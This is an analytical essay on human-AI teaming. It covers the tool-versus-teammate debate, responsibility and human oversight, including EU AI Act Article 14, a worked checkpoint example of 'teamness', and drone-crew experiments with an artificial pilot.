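| James McCarthy | An autonomous system can be a teammate if it can also coordinate and cooperate |
| Joseph Lyons | Machines can be teammates, but many are tools that are sometimes "teammate-like" |
| Christopher Miller | Machines can be either, and researchers should allow for "teammate" because users already treat them that way |
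| Michael Rayo | Both words mislead, so designers should start from the joint activity |
| Stephen Gilbert | The labels do not help much, and people need accurate mental models of what the agent can do |

Gilbert's position is the most practical. He compares an AI agent to an uncle who has had a stroke and understands everything but sometimes cannot find a word. Visitors know to be patient with him once his relatives have explained this. Likewise, it is useful for an officer to know that the software does badly in low sun, whether or not anyone calls it a team member.

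### The sidekick

In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) propose calling AI a "sidekick" rather than a tool or a teammate. They design AI prototypes for defence and other high-pressure work, and they found the debate "quite sterile" for people who have to build something. Their model is characters such as Batman's partner Robin and his butler Alfred. A sidekick does some of the hero's work and makes the rest easier, anticipating what the hero needs without getting in the way.

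To turn this into guidance, the team looked back over more than a dozen of its projects and voted on which principles they had in common. The six they chose tell designers to:

- automate chores that do not need a human brain;
- fit the user's way of working, and let the user turn the help off;
- make the system reliable and open about its limits;
- collect feedback so that it improves;
- prefer a simple display to a clever one;
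- adapt explanations to the user and the situation.

One prototype, ALFRED, searches hundreds of thousands of documents for Army intelligence analysts and recommends which to read now and which to read later. Another, CHEWBACCA, shows junior Navy aircraft mechanics step-by-step instructions through augmented-reality glasses. A third, MAVERICK, helps missile defence analysts find patterns in simulation results they do not have time to work through.

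Most of the principles are sensible, but a designer of supertools could adopt nearly all of them. The more distinctive advice, that a sidekick should learn the user's preferences and stay discreet, has risks. Discretion can hide a problem, as when an autopilot quietly corrects for ice on a wing. ALFRED treats everything an analyst does as feedback, so an analyst who already favours one explanation of events might receive more and more documents that support it. Bruni and colleagues do mention complacency and getting stuck on a merely adequate solution among the risks a machine introduces.

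They report no measurements of whether analysts or mechanics did better with a sidekick, and they consider only pairs of one person and one system. They also have a commercial interest, since "Sidekick" is a trademark of Aptima, where two of the three work. The word also doesn't seem to avoid the debate, because most readers of the comics would call Robin a member of Batman's team.

### Responsibility

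The argument from responsibility is that an AI system is not a team member because team members answer for their part of the work and an AI system cannot answer for anything. Answering for something means being the one whom others can ask for reasons and can blame, retrain, sue or dismiss. An AI system may give reasons when someone asks, but Etzioni warns that its explanations can differ from the process that led to the answer. Nobody can sue an AI system, and it loses nothing when it is wrong.

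In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for a related problem with machines that learn. If neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted what such a machine would do, blaming either seems unfair, and there may be nobody else to blame. Complex machines also make it easier for people to excuse themselves. Miller observes that he blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but is more likely to blame the machine when a computer or robot does something harmful.

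The first premise is too strong. A handler answers for a search dog, and a senior doctor answers for much of what a medical student does on the ward, yet the dog and the student can both be part of a team. A team needs some person to answer for each part of the work. That gives an organisation good reason to decide in advance who answers for the AI system's part, but it only weakly supports denying that the system is a member.

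A critic could reply that the handler has trained with the dog for years and knows when to doubt it, while the officer has little idea why the software displays "match". This is a good reply, because it is fair to hold people responsible for another member's work only if they understand it well enough to notice mistakes and have enough control to correct them. Whether an officer can do this depends on the software's design and the officer's training. Calling the software a tool would not make it any easier.

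### Why a person keeps the final decision

Organisations usually deal with the responsibility gap by giving a person the final decision. Karen Panetta, an engineering professor at Tufts University, told Communications of the ACM that a human must make decisions about diagnosis and treatment, and that someone must verify what the AI decides. Talamadupula allows exceptions for places such as the deep sea, where AI will sometimes have to make every decision.

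Human supervision matters for more than accuracy. Cohen and colleagues cite the view that it is vital even where it may not improve performance much. A patient who was given the wrong treatment can ask the doctor why, and so can a court, which gives the doctor a reason to examine the scan carefully.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 of the final Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific than the draft about what the overseer must be able to do. Providers must design the system so that the overseer can understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.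 These requirements answer some of the complaints about the draft, but the Act still does not specify how often an overseer should catch an error. A company could therefore provide every required control and have an overseer who almost never uses them.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The airport checkpoint would probably be exempt even then, because the Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

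### When a veto fails

The right to overrule a machine is of little use to people who lack the time and information to exercise it. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

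The system had classified the Tornado as a missile heading for the battery's own radar, which made a veto especially difficult. If the system was right, a crew that hesitated might be killed. An operator in that position needs some evidence from outside the system, but cannot find it with an unclear display and only a few seconds. An officer at passport control, by contrast, has two faces to compare and can safely take another minute.

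It also matters what happens when a confused or overloaded operator does nothing. A machine that the operator can only veto will go ahead, while one that needs approval will not. Requiring approval would have given both aircraft a better chance, but it would also make the battery slower to respond to a real missile. The checkpoint doesn't face this trade-off, because waiting there only makes the queue longer.

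The Patriot cases weaken the idea that giving a human the final decision closes the responsibility gap. The operators had formal authority, but it would be unfair to hold them responsible as if they had identified the aircraft themselves. Investigators can always find the person who failed to press a button, but whether that person could reasonably have known to press it depends in large part on whoever designed the display, chose the time limit and planned the training.

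### Unequal authority

One objection is that if a person can always overrule the AI system and the system can never overrule the person, the system may seem to be an instrument rather than a team member. Groom and Nass doubted that people could regard machines as equals on a team. But team members don't have to be equals. A captain outranks a first officer and a surgeon outranks the nurses, and they still work as teams.

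Surgical teams are a useful test because their hierarchy changes during the work. Barth and colleagues (2015) and van den Oever and Schraagen (2021) studied how nurses, surgeons and assistants communicate in the operating theatre, and found that the hierarchy loosened and returned depending on how complex the procedure was and how critical the situation was. While it was loose, people at different levels explored the problem together and helped set the direction.

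This is good evidence that unequal authority does not rule out a team. It is weaker evidence that the checkpoint is a team, because the hierarchy there never loosens. The surgical case also differs in who is responsible. A nurse who takes the lead for a few minutes is a qualified professional who can answer for what happens, but if an AI system took the lead, someone else would have to answer for it.

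An AI system could still have some influence without having the final word. If a nurse counts the swabs before the surgeon closes the wound and finds one missing, the surgeon remains in charge but will normally stop while the team looks for it. The face-matching software could similarly hold the gate and prompt a second look when the officer approves a doubtful face. Etzioni recommends considering whether an AI system's action can be reversed, and a short delay is easy to reverse. The officer would still decide, but the software would have a larger part in the decision than it does now, which would make the two more like a team. The Arizona State group proposed dropping the yes-or-no question partly to allow for such differences.

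## Teamness as a matter of degree

*From Teams to Teamness*, published in 2023 by Nancy Cooke and seven co-authors, proposes that researchers ask how much "teamness" a group's interactions show instead of arguing about whether the group is a team. The paper grew out of a spring 2022 seminar at Arizona State University, where Cooke and a group of students reviewed recent research on team cognition, which is the remembering, assessing, planning and deciding that a team does as a unit. The class kept returning to the question of what a team is.

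The paper argues for a way of describing teams but does not test it with an experiment. *Future of Team Research* (2024), written for a panel at a large human factors conference, takes the same position and holds that there is no longer a definitive answer to who or what a team is.

### Three groups of dancers

Cooke and her co-authors ask readers to picture three groups of dancers. Members of a folk-dance troupe dance in pairs, and each dancer's steps depend on where their partner and the other dancers are. Line dancers do the same simple steps together, though any of them could do them alone. People in a club dance their own way to the same music. The troupe seems more of a team than the line dancers, and the people in the club do not seem to be a team at all until someone starts a line dance and they join in.

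The ranking seems right, probably because of interdependence. If a dancer in the troupe sprains an ankle, their partner cannot continue the steps. If a line dancer does, the others close the gap, and if someone in the club does, nobody notices. The club also shows that a group can become more team-like within a minute without anyone joining or leaving, which is hard to describe with a definition based on membership, roles and goals.

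In 2012 Hollenbeck, Beersma and Schouten had already proposed rating teams on how much their members differ in skills and authority and on how stable the team is over time. Cooke and her co-authors thought such schemes were too laborious for tracking changes within a team, and they doubted that dimensions taken from conventional teams would suit a person working with a machine.

They looked at what the members do together instead. They started from interactive team cognition, a theory that treats a team's thinking as an activity found in its members' interactions rather than as knowledge in their heads. They added that this activity arises when members engage in acts of interdependence and stops when they merely work side by side. Teamness is the extent to which a group's interactions involve this activity. Two airport officers in neighbouring lanes would have almost no teamness for most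 of a morning, but a good deal during the two minutes they spend puzzling over a doubtful passport together.

### Five candidate dimensions

The paper offers five candidate dimensions, in the form of questions with examples.

Composition concerns who or what the members are. Some people fish with dolphins or herd sheep with dogs, and the animals do things the people cannot. The authors think sophisticated machines can play a similar role, and mention a robot that searches for explosives ahead of soldiers and exchanges data with them. They describe the robot as an integral part of "the team or system", which leaves open whether it and the soldiers form a team, as critics dispute.

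Role heterogeneity is the extent to which members do different jobs. In "centaur" chess, a person and a chess program choose each move together, so both do much the same work. What military planners call a mosaic team is a large, temporary group with many kinds of expertise, but some members' roles overlap so that one can stand in for another.

The degree to which team members share a goal and an identity can also vary. A search dog and its handler probably understand the goal differently, and colleagues on different continents may disagree about what their team is for. In a military operation that spans land, air and sea, each unit has its own goal as well as the common one, and researchers do not yet know how the two goals affect each other.

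The paper bases its discussion of authority on the surgical teams whose hierarchy loosens and then returns during an operation. It adds that some machines can start or join a negotiation with a person, which takes them beyond ordinary supervisory control even if the person still outranks them.

Finally, how much team members depend on each other changes as they work. Two pilots may work on separate tasks for hours at cruising altitude, then depend on each other from second to second when an engine fails.

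The authors expected more dimensions than these, and researchers have since tried to derive them from data. *The Characteristics of Medical Teams* (2025) started from 29 academic articles, 13 blogs and 7 videos about healthcare teams. The researchers counted frequent words and phrases to arrive at 50 statements, such as "The team has a distinct leader". Three researchers rated how similar each pair of statements was, and a factor analysis, which finds a few underlying dimensions behind many items, produced eight dimensions. *The Characteristics of Learning Teams* (2025) applied much the same method to groups of students and found six.

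Only three dimensions appear for both students and hospital staff: how well members communicate and get on, how much they differ in skill and outlook, and how strongly a goal motivates them. Relying on other members is a separate dimension for students but not for hospital staff, although every definition of a team includes interdependence.

These studies are weaker than they look because none of them observed any teams. Three people's ratings can show which sentences about teams seem alike to them, but not how actual teams vary. Some of the healthcare dimensions also have little to do with how much a group is a team. A trauma team works in a more complex environment than the staff of a vaccination clinic, but that alone does not make it more of a team.

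*From Teams to Teamness* has a similar problem because it uses its central word in two ways. It defines teamness as an extent, so a group can have more or less of it, but it also describes a "multidimensional space of teamness" in which each team has a position. To convert a position into an amount, researchers would have to decide which end of each dimension counts as more team-like. For example, they would have to decide whether a strict hierarchy raises or lowers teamness, and whether replacing a person with a machine does. They would also have to decide how much weight to give each dimension. Suppose we compare a surgical team that has a rigid hierarchy and very tight interdependence with a committee of equals who hardly need each other. Which has more teamness depends on the weights, and there is no agreed set of them.

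Some comparisons do not need weights. If the face-matching system at the checkpoint could also ask the officer for a better photograph, the officer and the system would be more interdependent and the same on everything else, so their teamness would be higher. Designers mostly want to compare two versions of the same arrangement, so the missing weights matter less to them than to someone who wants to rank arrangements in hospitals against those in airports.

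Berretta and colleagues describe a different scale, which runs from co-existence through cooperation and collaboration to teaming. Contact becomes closer and more interdependent at each step, and teaming adds social bonding. Named steps are easier to use than a space with five or more dimensions, but requiring social bonding has the same fault as their definition's requirement of trust.

### Output that nobody can divide

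Later in 2023, Cohen, Cooke and colleagues proposed a more precise claim about decision support, that teamness emerges to the extent that interdependent interactions between people and AI produce cognitive outputs that "cannot be broken down into individual human or AI contributions". A cognitive output is a product of thinking, such as a diagnosis, a plan or a decision to let a traveller through.

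They add that this holds whether or not the person and the AI system have distinct roles. The National Academies committee had required an AI system to take on roles and responsibilities to count as a team member, and O'Neill's definition requires distinct roles. Cohen and colleagues were right to drop this condition. In centaur chess the person and the program both evaluate moves, and it would be odd if that made them less of a team than a pair in which the program plays alone and the person does an unrelated chore. Dropping the condition also allows the *Rocket League* pairs to count as teams.

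The stricter claim does not quite fit the dancers. A folk troupe that performs its choreography perfectly could rehearse every part separately, and someone could reconstruct the whole dance from recordings of the parts. The parts become hard to separate only when dancers adjust to each other, as when one lands late and the partner stretches a turn to cover it. On this view, a troupe would show more teamness when covering mistakes than when performing perfectly. This is a little strange but probably correct, because in a perfect performance the choreographer has done the coordinating in advance.

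### Two rules for one checkpoint

Suppose an officer and a face-matching system each judge the same 100 pairs of faces. Working alone, the officer is right on 85 and the system on 92. Both are right on 80, and both are wrong on 3.

Under rule A, each answers separately and gives a degree of confidence, and the more confident answer wins. This gets 95 pairs right, three more than the system alone. The gain is plausible, since *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise faces in poor pictures, notes that combined judgements are significantly more accurate than individual ones. (It found no evidence that anyone combines them this way in operational use.)

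Under rule B, the officer and the system question each other and can ask for new pictures. The system reports that the ears match but glare hides the jaw. The officer moves the traveller out of the light, asks for another photograph, and tells the system to ignore a scar. They continue until they settle on an answer. Suppose they get 91 pairs right this way.

| Result when each works alone | Pairs | Right under rule A | Right under rule B |
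|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Only the system right | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Only the officer right | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 95 | 91 |

Every result under rule A can be worked out from the officer's and the system's separate records. The officer could judge the faces on Monday, the system could judge them on Tuesday in another city, and a clerk could work out all 100 results on Wednesday. Rule A therefore improves accuracy even though the officer and the system do not work as a team.

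The clerk could not do this for rule B. On six pairs, the officer and the system gave the same answer alone but a different one together, so no method of choosing between their recorded answers could produce the joint answer. They corrected a wrong answer on two of those pairs and abandoned a right one on the other four. Rule B may well have teamness, but it does slightly worse than the system alone.

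An airport that cared only about accuracy should choose rule A. Teamness is therefore not a measure of decision quality, and experiments are needed to determine whether it tends to improve decisions.

Cohen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether performance is an effect of teamness or part of it. They write that teamness affects how far a team performs beyond the sum of its parts, but a few paragraphs later they call a team's decision-making performance "a dimension of teamness". If performance were part of teamness, rule A would have some teamness because of its 95 correct answers, even though the officer and the system never interact. Testing whether teamness improves performance would also be circular. Their main claim works better if teamness doesn't include performance.

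### What the records leave out

Whether anyone can divide an output into individual contributions depends partly on what was recorded. An investigator who has only the two lists of solo answers can't explain the six surprising results under rule B. With a full transcript, the investigator could go through those results and attribute each step to the officer or the system. On one pair, for example, the officer noticed the glare, the system compared the new photograph, and the officer accepted the result. Does the transcript make the output divisible and remove the teamness?

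Installing a recorder doesn't make two parties less of a team, because listing their contributions is different from dividing the credit. If a safe opens only with two keys, everyone can see who turned which key, but nobody can sensibly say that one person opened 60 percent of it. The transcript for rule B lists the contributions, but they depended on each other. There was a new photograph only because the officer responded to the system's uncertainty, and it was useful only because the system could compare it.

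Information theory offers a more exact version of this idea. Let H stand for what the person contributes, A for what the AI contributes, and Y for the outcome. Partial information decomposition splits what H and A together reveal about Y into four parts:

information in H and A about Y = redundant + unique to H + unique to A + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) states that synergy requires at least two contributing inputs, so removing any one of them destroys some of it, as with the two keys.

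*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) applied such a decomposition to 3,038 trials in which 343 people answered questions with an AI model's help. For each trial, the researchers recorded whether the person's provisional answer was correct, whether the model usually got that question right, and whether the final answer was correct. The part unique to the AI was exactly zero, and the part unique to the person was positive. The researchers take this as evidence that people were not simply copying the AI.

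The AI may still have contributed to the final answer despite the zero. The provisional answer already contained all the information that the AI variable provided about the final answer, so the method could not separate the AI's contribution from the person's. The researchers had also recorded how often the model usually answered a question correctly, rather than what it told a particular person, and they acknowledge that the analysis does not fully capture the AI's side of the dialogue. Better records of the same conversations might well have given a different split.

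Synergy is also broader than teamness. Rule A probably has some synergy in the mathematical sense, because nobody can tell whose answer was chosen without knowing how confident both the officer and the system were. Yet the two never respond to each other. Cohen and colleagues require interdependent interaction as well as an indivisible output, and without the interaction requirement, this measure would not exclude rule A.

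Requiring interdependence to be mutual also keeps automation bias from counting as teamness. Automation bias at the ordinary checkpoint, too, makes results differ from the officer's solo record. If that difference were enough, the officers who trusted the system most uncritically would be the best team members. Because the influence runs only one way, it is not mutual interdependence.

If a tired officer presses the wrong button, that result can't be predicted from the solo records either. Some of the four answers lost under rule B might be such mistakes. A researcher could check by repeating the pairs to see whether the same exchanges led to the same changes of mind. The researcher could also give the new photographs to the officer and the system separately. If the system alone gets the two hard pairs right with the second picture, better pictures explain those results, and the conversation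 matters only because it led someone to take them.

A workable version of the claim would therefore require that the result differ from what the separate records predict, and that the difference come from each side responding to the other. This is stricter than what Cohen and colleagues wrote but seems close to what they meant.

### A person with a search engine

Suppose a doctor who cannot identify a rash enters the symptoms into a search engine, sees a disease she had forgotten, adds the patient's recent travel to the search, and reaches a diagnosis. She would not have reached it alone, and the search engine would not have produced it without her second query. The diagnosis seems as hard to divide between them as the answers under rule B, yet few people would call the doctor and the search engine a team.

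One might object that the diagnosis was hers all along, since the search only reminded her of something she knew. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) rejects this kind of objection. It counts a person's knowledge as joint if that knowledge affects the outcome only when the AI draws it out, because no record of the person's solo answers contains it. This reasoning is consistent but too broad, since it would also count as joint any knowledge that a pilot uses only when prompted by a printed checklist or a colleague's cough.

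Deliberate, long-term use is not enough to make a person and a system a team. Hughes and Habli mention that people usually form teams on purpose and for more than one interaction, which could separate teams from simple tool use. But the doctor may also have chosen her search engine deliberately and used it every day for fifteen years.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how closely a person and an AI system work on a single task from how far they work together across many. A user who asks a chatbot to draft an email to a doctor and sends the draft unchanged is at the loose end of the first scale. A user who evaluates the draft, refines the request and repeats the cycle until the result is right is at the close end. Someone who consults a chatbot every few months is at the loose end of the second scale, and someone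 who relies on it for many kinds of work and knows what it does badly is much further along. An automatic insulin pump is only in the middle of the second scale, although it is attached to its user all day, because it does only one task.

The doctor's search would score fairly high on both scales, so by these measures it differs only in degree from the cases that researchers call teaming. A defender of teamness can accept this and say that the doctor and an ordinary search engine have a little of it. They would have more if the search engine asked whether the patient had been abroad, and still more if it raised a serious possibility again after detecting that the doctor had dismissed it too quickly.

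This is a reasonable reply, and it is the main advantage of a graded concept. The drawback is that "this system has teamness" tells the reader almost nothing, because it is true of nearly any system that responds to its user. Only comparisons are informative, such as that rule B has more teamness than rule A. A manufacturer who advertises a product as having teamness should have to name the product or system it is being compared with.

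### When someone needs a yes or no

Courts, insurers and safety regulators often have to make yes-or-no decisions. Knowing that the checkpoint had a moderate degree of teamness does little to help a judge decide whether the officer or the manufacturer is liable for a wrongful arrest.

Even as a matter of degree, teamness could have different thresholds for different purposes. Blood alcohol varies continuously, but the law still sets limits for it, with a lower limit for airline pilots than for drivers. Similarly, an airport might train officers together with the software once the two depend on each other at all, while a regulator might demand new safety tests only when the software starts to influence what the officer looks at. But teamness has no agreed measure, as blood alcohol does, so any legal threshold would be arbitrary for now.

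A threshold would also help less with liability than one might hope. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* treats teaming as a process rather than a fixed structure, and calls for clear lines of authority and responsibility between people and machines. It also warns that organisations using AI without a theory of how it should work with people risk diffusing responsibility and making decisions that are faster but harder to justify. High teamness could make this worse. Under rule A, an investigator can look up whose answer was used and ask why that party was so confident, but under rule B, it makes less sense to ask whose mistake it was the better the officer and the system work as a unit.

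The law can hold someone responsible without working out how much each party contributed. If chemicals from two companies together poison a river, courts in many countries can hold each company liable for all the damage when nobody can separate their shares. The officer and the software are a harder case because nobody can sue the software. The airport and the manufacturer would have to agree beforehand which of them is responsible for a joint decision, and keep a transcript of the exchanges between the officer and the software. Even if the transcript can't show how much each contributed to the answer, it can show whether the officer had a fair chance to notice that something was wrong.

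## How team properties arise from repeated interaction

Under rule B, a single conversation between the officer and the face-matching system produced some answers that neither had given alone. People who work together repeatedly can also develop lasting group properties, such as a habit of warning each other about bad light. Researchers call it emergence when interactions between members produce a property of the group. The two main theories of how team cognition emerges are an older one that starts from what members know, and interactive team cognition, which inspired the idea of teamness.

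The choice between the theories matters more when one team member is a machine, because researchers can't usefully give the face-matching software a questionnaire about the task. They can, however, record what it displays and when, and what the officer does next.

### Knowledge in members' heads

The older theory starts from shared mental models, which Berretta and colleagues require of a team. These are teammates' matching pictures of the task and of each other. According to the National Academies committee, they cover the equipment, the task, how the team works together, and teammates' skills and preferences. Teammates whose pictures match need to talk less. For example, a nurse who expects the same next step as the surgeon can have the right instrument ready before the surgeon asks.

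Team members' pictures of the situation also have to be accurate. Two pilots who share a wrong belief about their altitude could crash because neither would correct the other.

There is a lot of evidence that such knowledge matters. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, whose 2010 meta-analysis the committee cites, pooled 65 studies and found that shared and distributed knowledge predicted a team's performance even after controlling for the team's behaviour and motivation. Much of this evidence is correlational, though, and success may itself lead team members to agree, because events keep matching their expectations.

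Transactive memory is a team's system for storing and retrieving knowledge that different members hold, and it depends on members knowing who knows what. A ward doctor does not need to remember every drug interaction if she knows that the pharmacist does. In 1995, Liang, Moreland and Argote trained students to assemble radios, either individually or in the groups they would later be tested in. When all the students were tested in groups a week later, those who had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes.

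The organisational psychologists Steve Kozlowski and Katherine Klein distinguished two forms of emergence in 2000. In composition, members contribute the same kind of thing, so an average or a measure of agreement describes the group well. In compilation, members contribute different things, and the group property is the pattern their contributions form. Cooke, Gorman and colleagues contrast a typing pool, where everyone does the same job independently, with a surgical team in *Theoretical Underpinning of Interactive Team Cognition*. A manager can learn most of what they need to know about the pool from its average typing speed, but the average skill of a surgical team is nearly useless, because a brilliant surgeon can't make up for an anaesthetist who hasn't noticed that the patient is waking.

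Shared mental models are a standard example of composition, while transactive memory is closer to compilation. If three people know the same things, they have an excellent shared mental model but almost nothing to gain from transactive memory. Composition also fits most human-AI teams poorly. For example, the officer's impression of a face and the software's numerical description of it are different kinds of thing, so nobody can average them.

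### An activity between members

Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2013) argue in *Interactive Team Cognition* that team cognition is an activity, not a property or a product, that it should be measured at the level of the team, and that it cannot be separated from its context. Under the knowledge theory, a drone crew still has team cognition when all its members are asleep, whereas under interactive team cognition it has none until they wake and communicate with each other.

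The theory accepts that members have knowledge, but Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) hold in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* that interactions are more directly connected with a team's effectiveness. For example, a crew with perfectly distributed knowledge can still fail if the navigator passes on the altitude limit thirty seconds too late.

Their evidence comes from a simulator in which three people fly a drone and photograph targets. In one experiment, ten crews talked over an intercom and ten used text chat, where recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a message. The text crews coordinated in a different, steadier pattern, but their scores were not significantly different. This fits the claim about context, since the channel changed how people with the same training worked together.

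In a second experiment, which bears more directly on the dispute, twenty crews flew five missions, and both their scores and the rated quality of their teamwork improved. The researchers tested members' knowledge of the task after the first and last missions and found no significant change in its accuracy or in how much members agreed. The crews had apparently improved without developing a better shared understanding of the task.

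This is suggestive, but the test only asked people to rate how closely terms such as "altitude" and "shutter speed" were related. It would have missed a navigator learning that this particular photographer likes to hear the altitude early. The researchers also measured knowledge of teamwork, where a defender of shared mental models would expect the improvement to show up, but they couldn't report the results because of problems with the data.

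The theories also differ on team situation awareness. In Mica Endsley's widely used account, a person's situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A team has shared awareness when its members' perceptions, understanding and projections are similar enough for them to act together. In interactive team cognition, a team has situation awareness when it notices a change and responds in time, with only the necessary members acting.

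Suppose headquarters adds a target during a mission. The navigator tells the pilot, who turns the drone, and the photographer learns of the new target only when the camera settings have to change. A questionnaire given during the turn would show a gap in the photographer's awareness, but on the interactive account the crew has responded well. Endsley's account can allow for this, because shared awareness need only cover what concerns everyone, but then someone has to decide in advance what concerns each crew member.

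### Three kinds of pilot

The same laboratory used a computer model as the pilot in crews that also had a navigator and a photographer. To take a good photograph, the crew has to communicate in a particular order. First the navigator gives the pilot the information about the next target, then the pilot and photographer negotiate a suitable altitude and speed, and then the photographer reports whether the photograph was good.

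The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the artificial pilot with ACT-R, a software framework that simulates human memory, perception and action. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it exchanged text messages with two human crew members. It had trouble processing the variety of messages people typed, so the researchers gave the crew members a template.

The researchers recruited 70 people and ran thirty crews, ten with each kind of pilot. The pilot was the computer model in the first group, an untrained recruit like the other two members in the second, and in the third an experimenter who knew the task and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes in one seven-hour session, with 11 or 12 targets per mission. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues,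 2018) presents the main results, and Cooke, Demir and McNeese's technical report gives the figures.

| Measure | Computer pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in processing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Rated quality of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
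| Inquiries about others, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Inquiries about others, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

McNeese and colleagues conclude that the crews with a computer pilot performed as well as the novice crews on whole missions but processed targets less efficiently. With ten crews of each kind, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in whole-mission performance. In four missions the computer pilot stopped interacting with its crew, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. That is reasonable for studying teamwork, but an air force would want to count the failures. If all four missions had scored zero, the average for crews with a computer pilot would have dropped from 293 to about 270, still above the novices' 249.

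Before the experiment, the computer pilot flew 120 test runs with simple software agents in the other two roles. Its own score averaged 889, well above the novice pilots' 765, but with real people it averaged only 608. Technical faults may explain some of the difference, but it is still a strong warning against judging an AI team member by how well it performs in tests without people. The pilot could fly, but it did much worse when the other members were people who forgot things, typed oddly and needed information before they thought to ask for it.

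The crews with an expert pilot did best on every measure of performance, and only their team scores rose across the missions. Their navigators and photographers were ordinary recruits, so one member who timed the exchange of information well may have improved the whole crew. However, the expert was also better at flying, and the team score includes time spent in alarm and warning states, which good flying reduces. To separate the two advantages, the experiment would have needed an expert flier who passed on information badly, or a mediocre flier who followed the script.

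The subtle coaching in this research appears to have come from the human expert, because team scores fell over the session in crews with the computer pilot. The National Academies committee instead credits the computer pilot with coaching its crew. The committee also cites a 2017 study by Hinski in which this kind of coaching improved teamwork in mock resuscitations, so using an AI system as a coach is worth pursuing, though this pilot did not coach its crew.

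### How the artificial pilot changed the humans

According to the committee, the problem was that the computer pilot could communicate but not coordinate. It did not anticipate what its teammates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the photographs. The human members then adopted its way of working, and coordination broke down across the crew, including between the two people.

Cooke, Demir and McNeese describe this as more "pulling" of information (asking for it) than "pushing" (offering it unprompted). The message counts only partly support this description. Crews with a computer pilot did offer fewer updates and repeat more requests, but they also made fewer inquiries than the other crews in both the first and the last mission. They seem to have both pulled and pushed less information.

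The change over time is better evidence. In the other two groups, inquiries fell during the session, probably because members learned what the others would need and sent it before anyone asked. In the crews with a computer pilot, inquiries hardly decreased, which suggests that this learning did not happen. Some doubt remains because these crews started with fewer inquiries, so the number had less room to fall.

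People may also behave differently simply because they think a teammate is a machine. In the earlier experiment with twenty crews, a form of Wizard-of-Oz study in which a hidden person plays the machine, all the pilots were human, but the researchers told the other members of half the crews that their pilot was a computer. The crews who were told this sent 696 suggestions, compared with 511 in the other crews. The researchers interpret this as a greater wish for control, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant overall. Afterwards, 90 percent of those who had supposedly worked with a computer said they had at some point suspected a human, though the question itself may have prompted the suspicion. Belief alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why the crews with a real computer pilot coordinated so poorly.

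The synthetic-teammate experiments fit interactive team cognition well, but they do not refute the knowledge theory. A proponent of shared mental models would say that the pilot failed because it lacked an adequate model of its teammates, and the committee itself thinks that an AI system needs a very deep model of its teammates for high-level coordination. To tell the theories apart, researchers could give the pilot a detailed model of its teammates but let it send messages only on request. If the crew still coordinated badly, knowledge would not be enough. They could also give a pilot without such a model a simple timetable for sending information. If that fixed most of the problem, the model would matter less than the committee thinks.

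Free conversation is a much smaller obstacle for current language models than it was for an AI pilot that needed a template, because they can process what people type. Timing is a separate problem, since an AI pilot that writes perfect English can still message the photographer about an altitude change after the drone has passed the target.

### Rigid and flexible crews

The researchers also looked at how each crew's coordination changed from moment to moment. *Team coordination dynamics*, an earlier study of human drone crews, had criticised the shared-mental-model approach for treating coordination as a fixed quantity that researchers can add up from individuals, and had tracked its fluctuations instead. Demir, Cooke and Amazeen (2018) extended this tracking to crews with artificial members in *A conceptual model of team dynamical behaviors and performance in human-autonomy teaming*.

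*Team Coordination and Effectiveness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) compares the stability of coordination with performance across the three kinds of crew. Crews scored highest, and had the best team situation awareness, when their coordination was metastable and flexible, meaning that they kept to a pattern for a while but could still depart from it. For example, a crew might handle nine targets in the usual order, drop the order when a new target appears, and return to it two minutes later. A rigid crew would stick to the order whatever happened, while an unstable crew would never settle into one.

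The crews with a computer pilot were too rigid. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* treats the crew, its controls and the aircraft as one system, and finds that this system reorganised itself less when the pilot was a computer. This affected how crews handled "roadblocks", such as a new target they had to fit in. Crews with an expert pilot had about four times the odds of overcoming a roadblock that novice crews had, and about seven times the odds of crews with the computer pilot. The difference between novice crews and crews with the computer pilot was not significant.

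The expert crews were better at nearly everything, so their flexibility may have accompanied good teamwork without causing it. The message template probably also made the crews with the computer pilot more rigid than the pilot alone would have. The results therefore don't establish that designers should make AI team members more flexible. Although a crew that always does the same thing looks well drilled, designers can fairly conclude that steady coordination is not in itself a sign of good teamwork.

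### An intensive-care team and its ventilator

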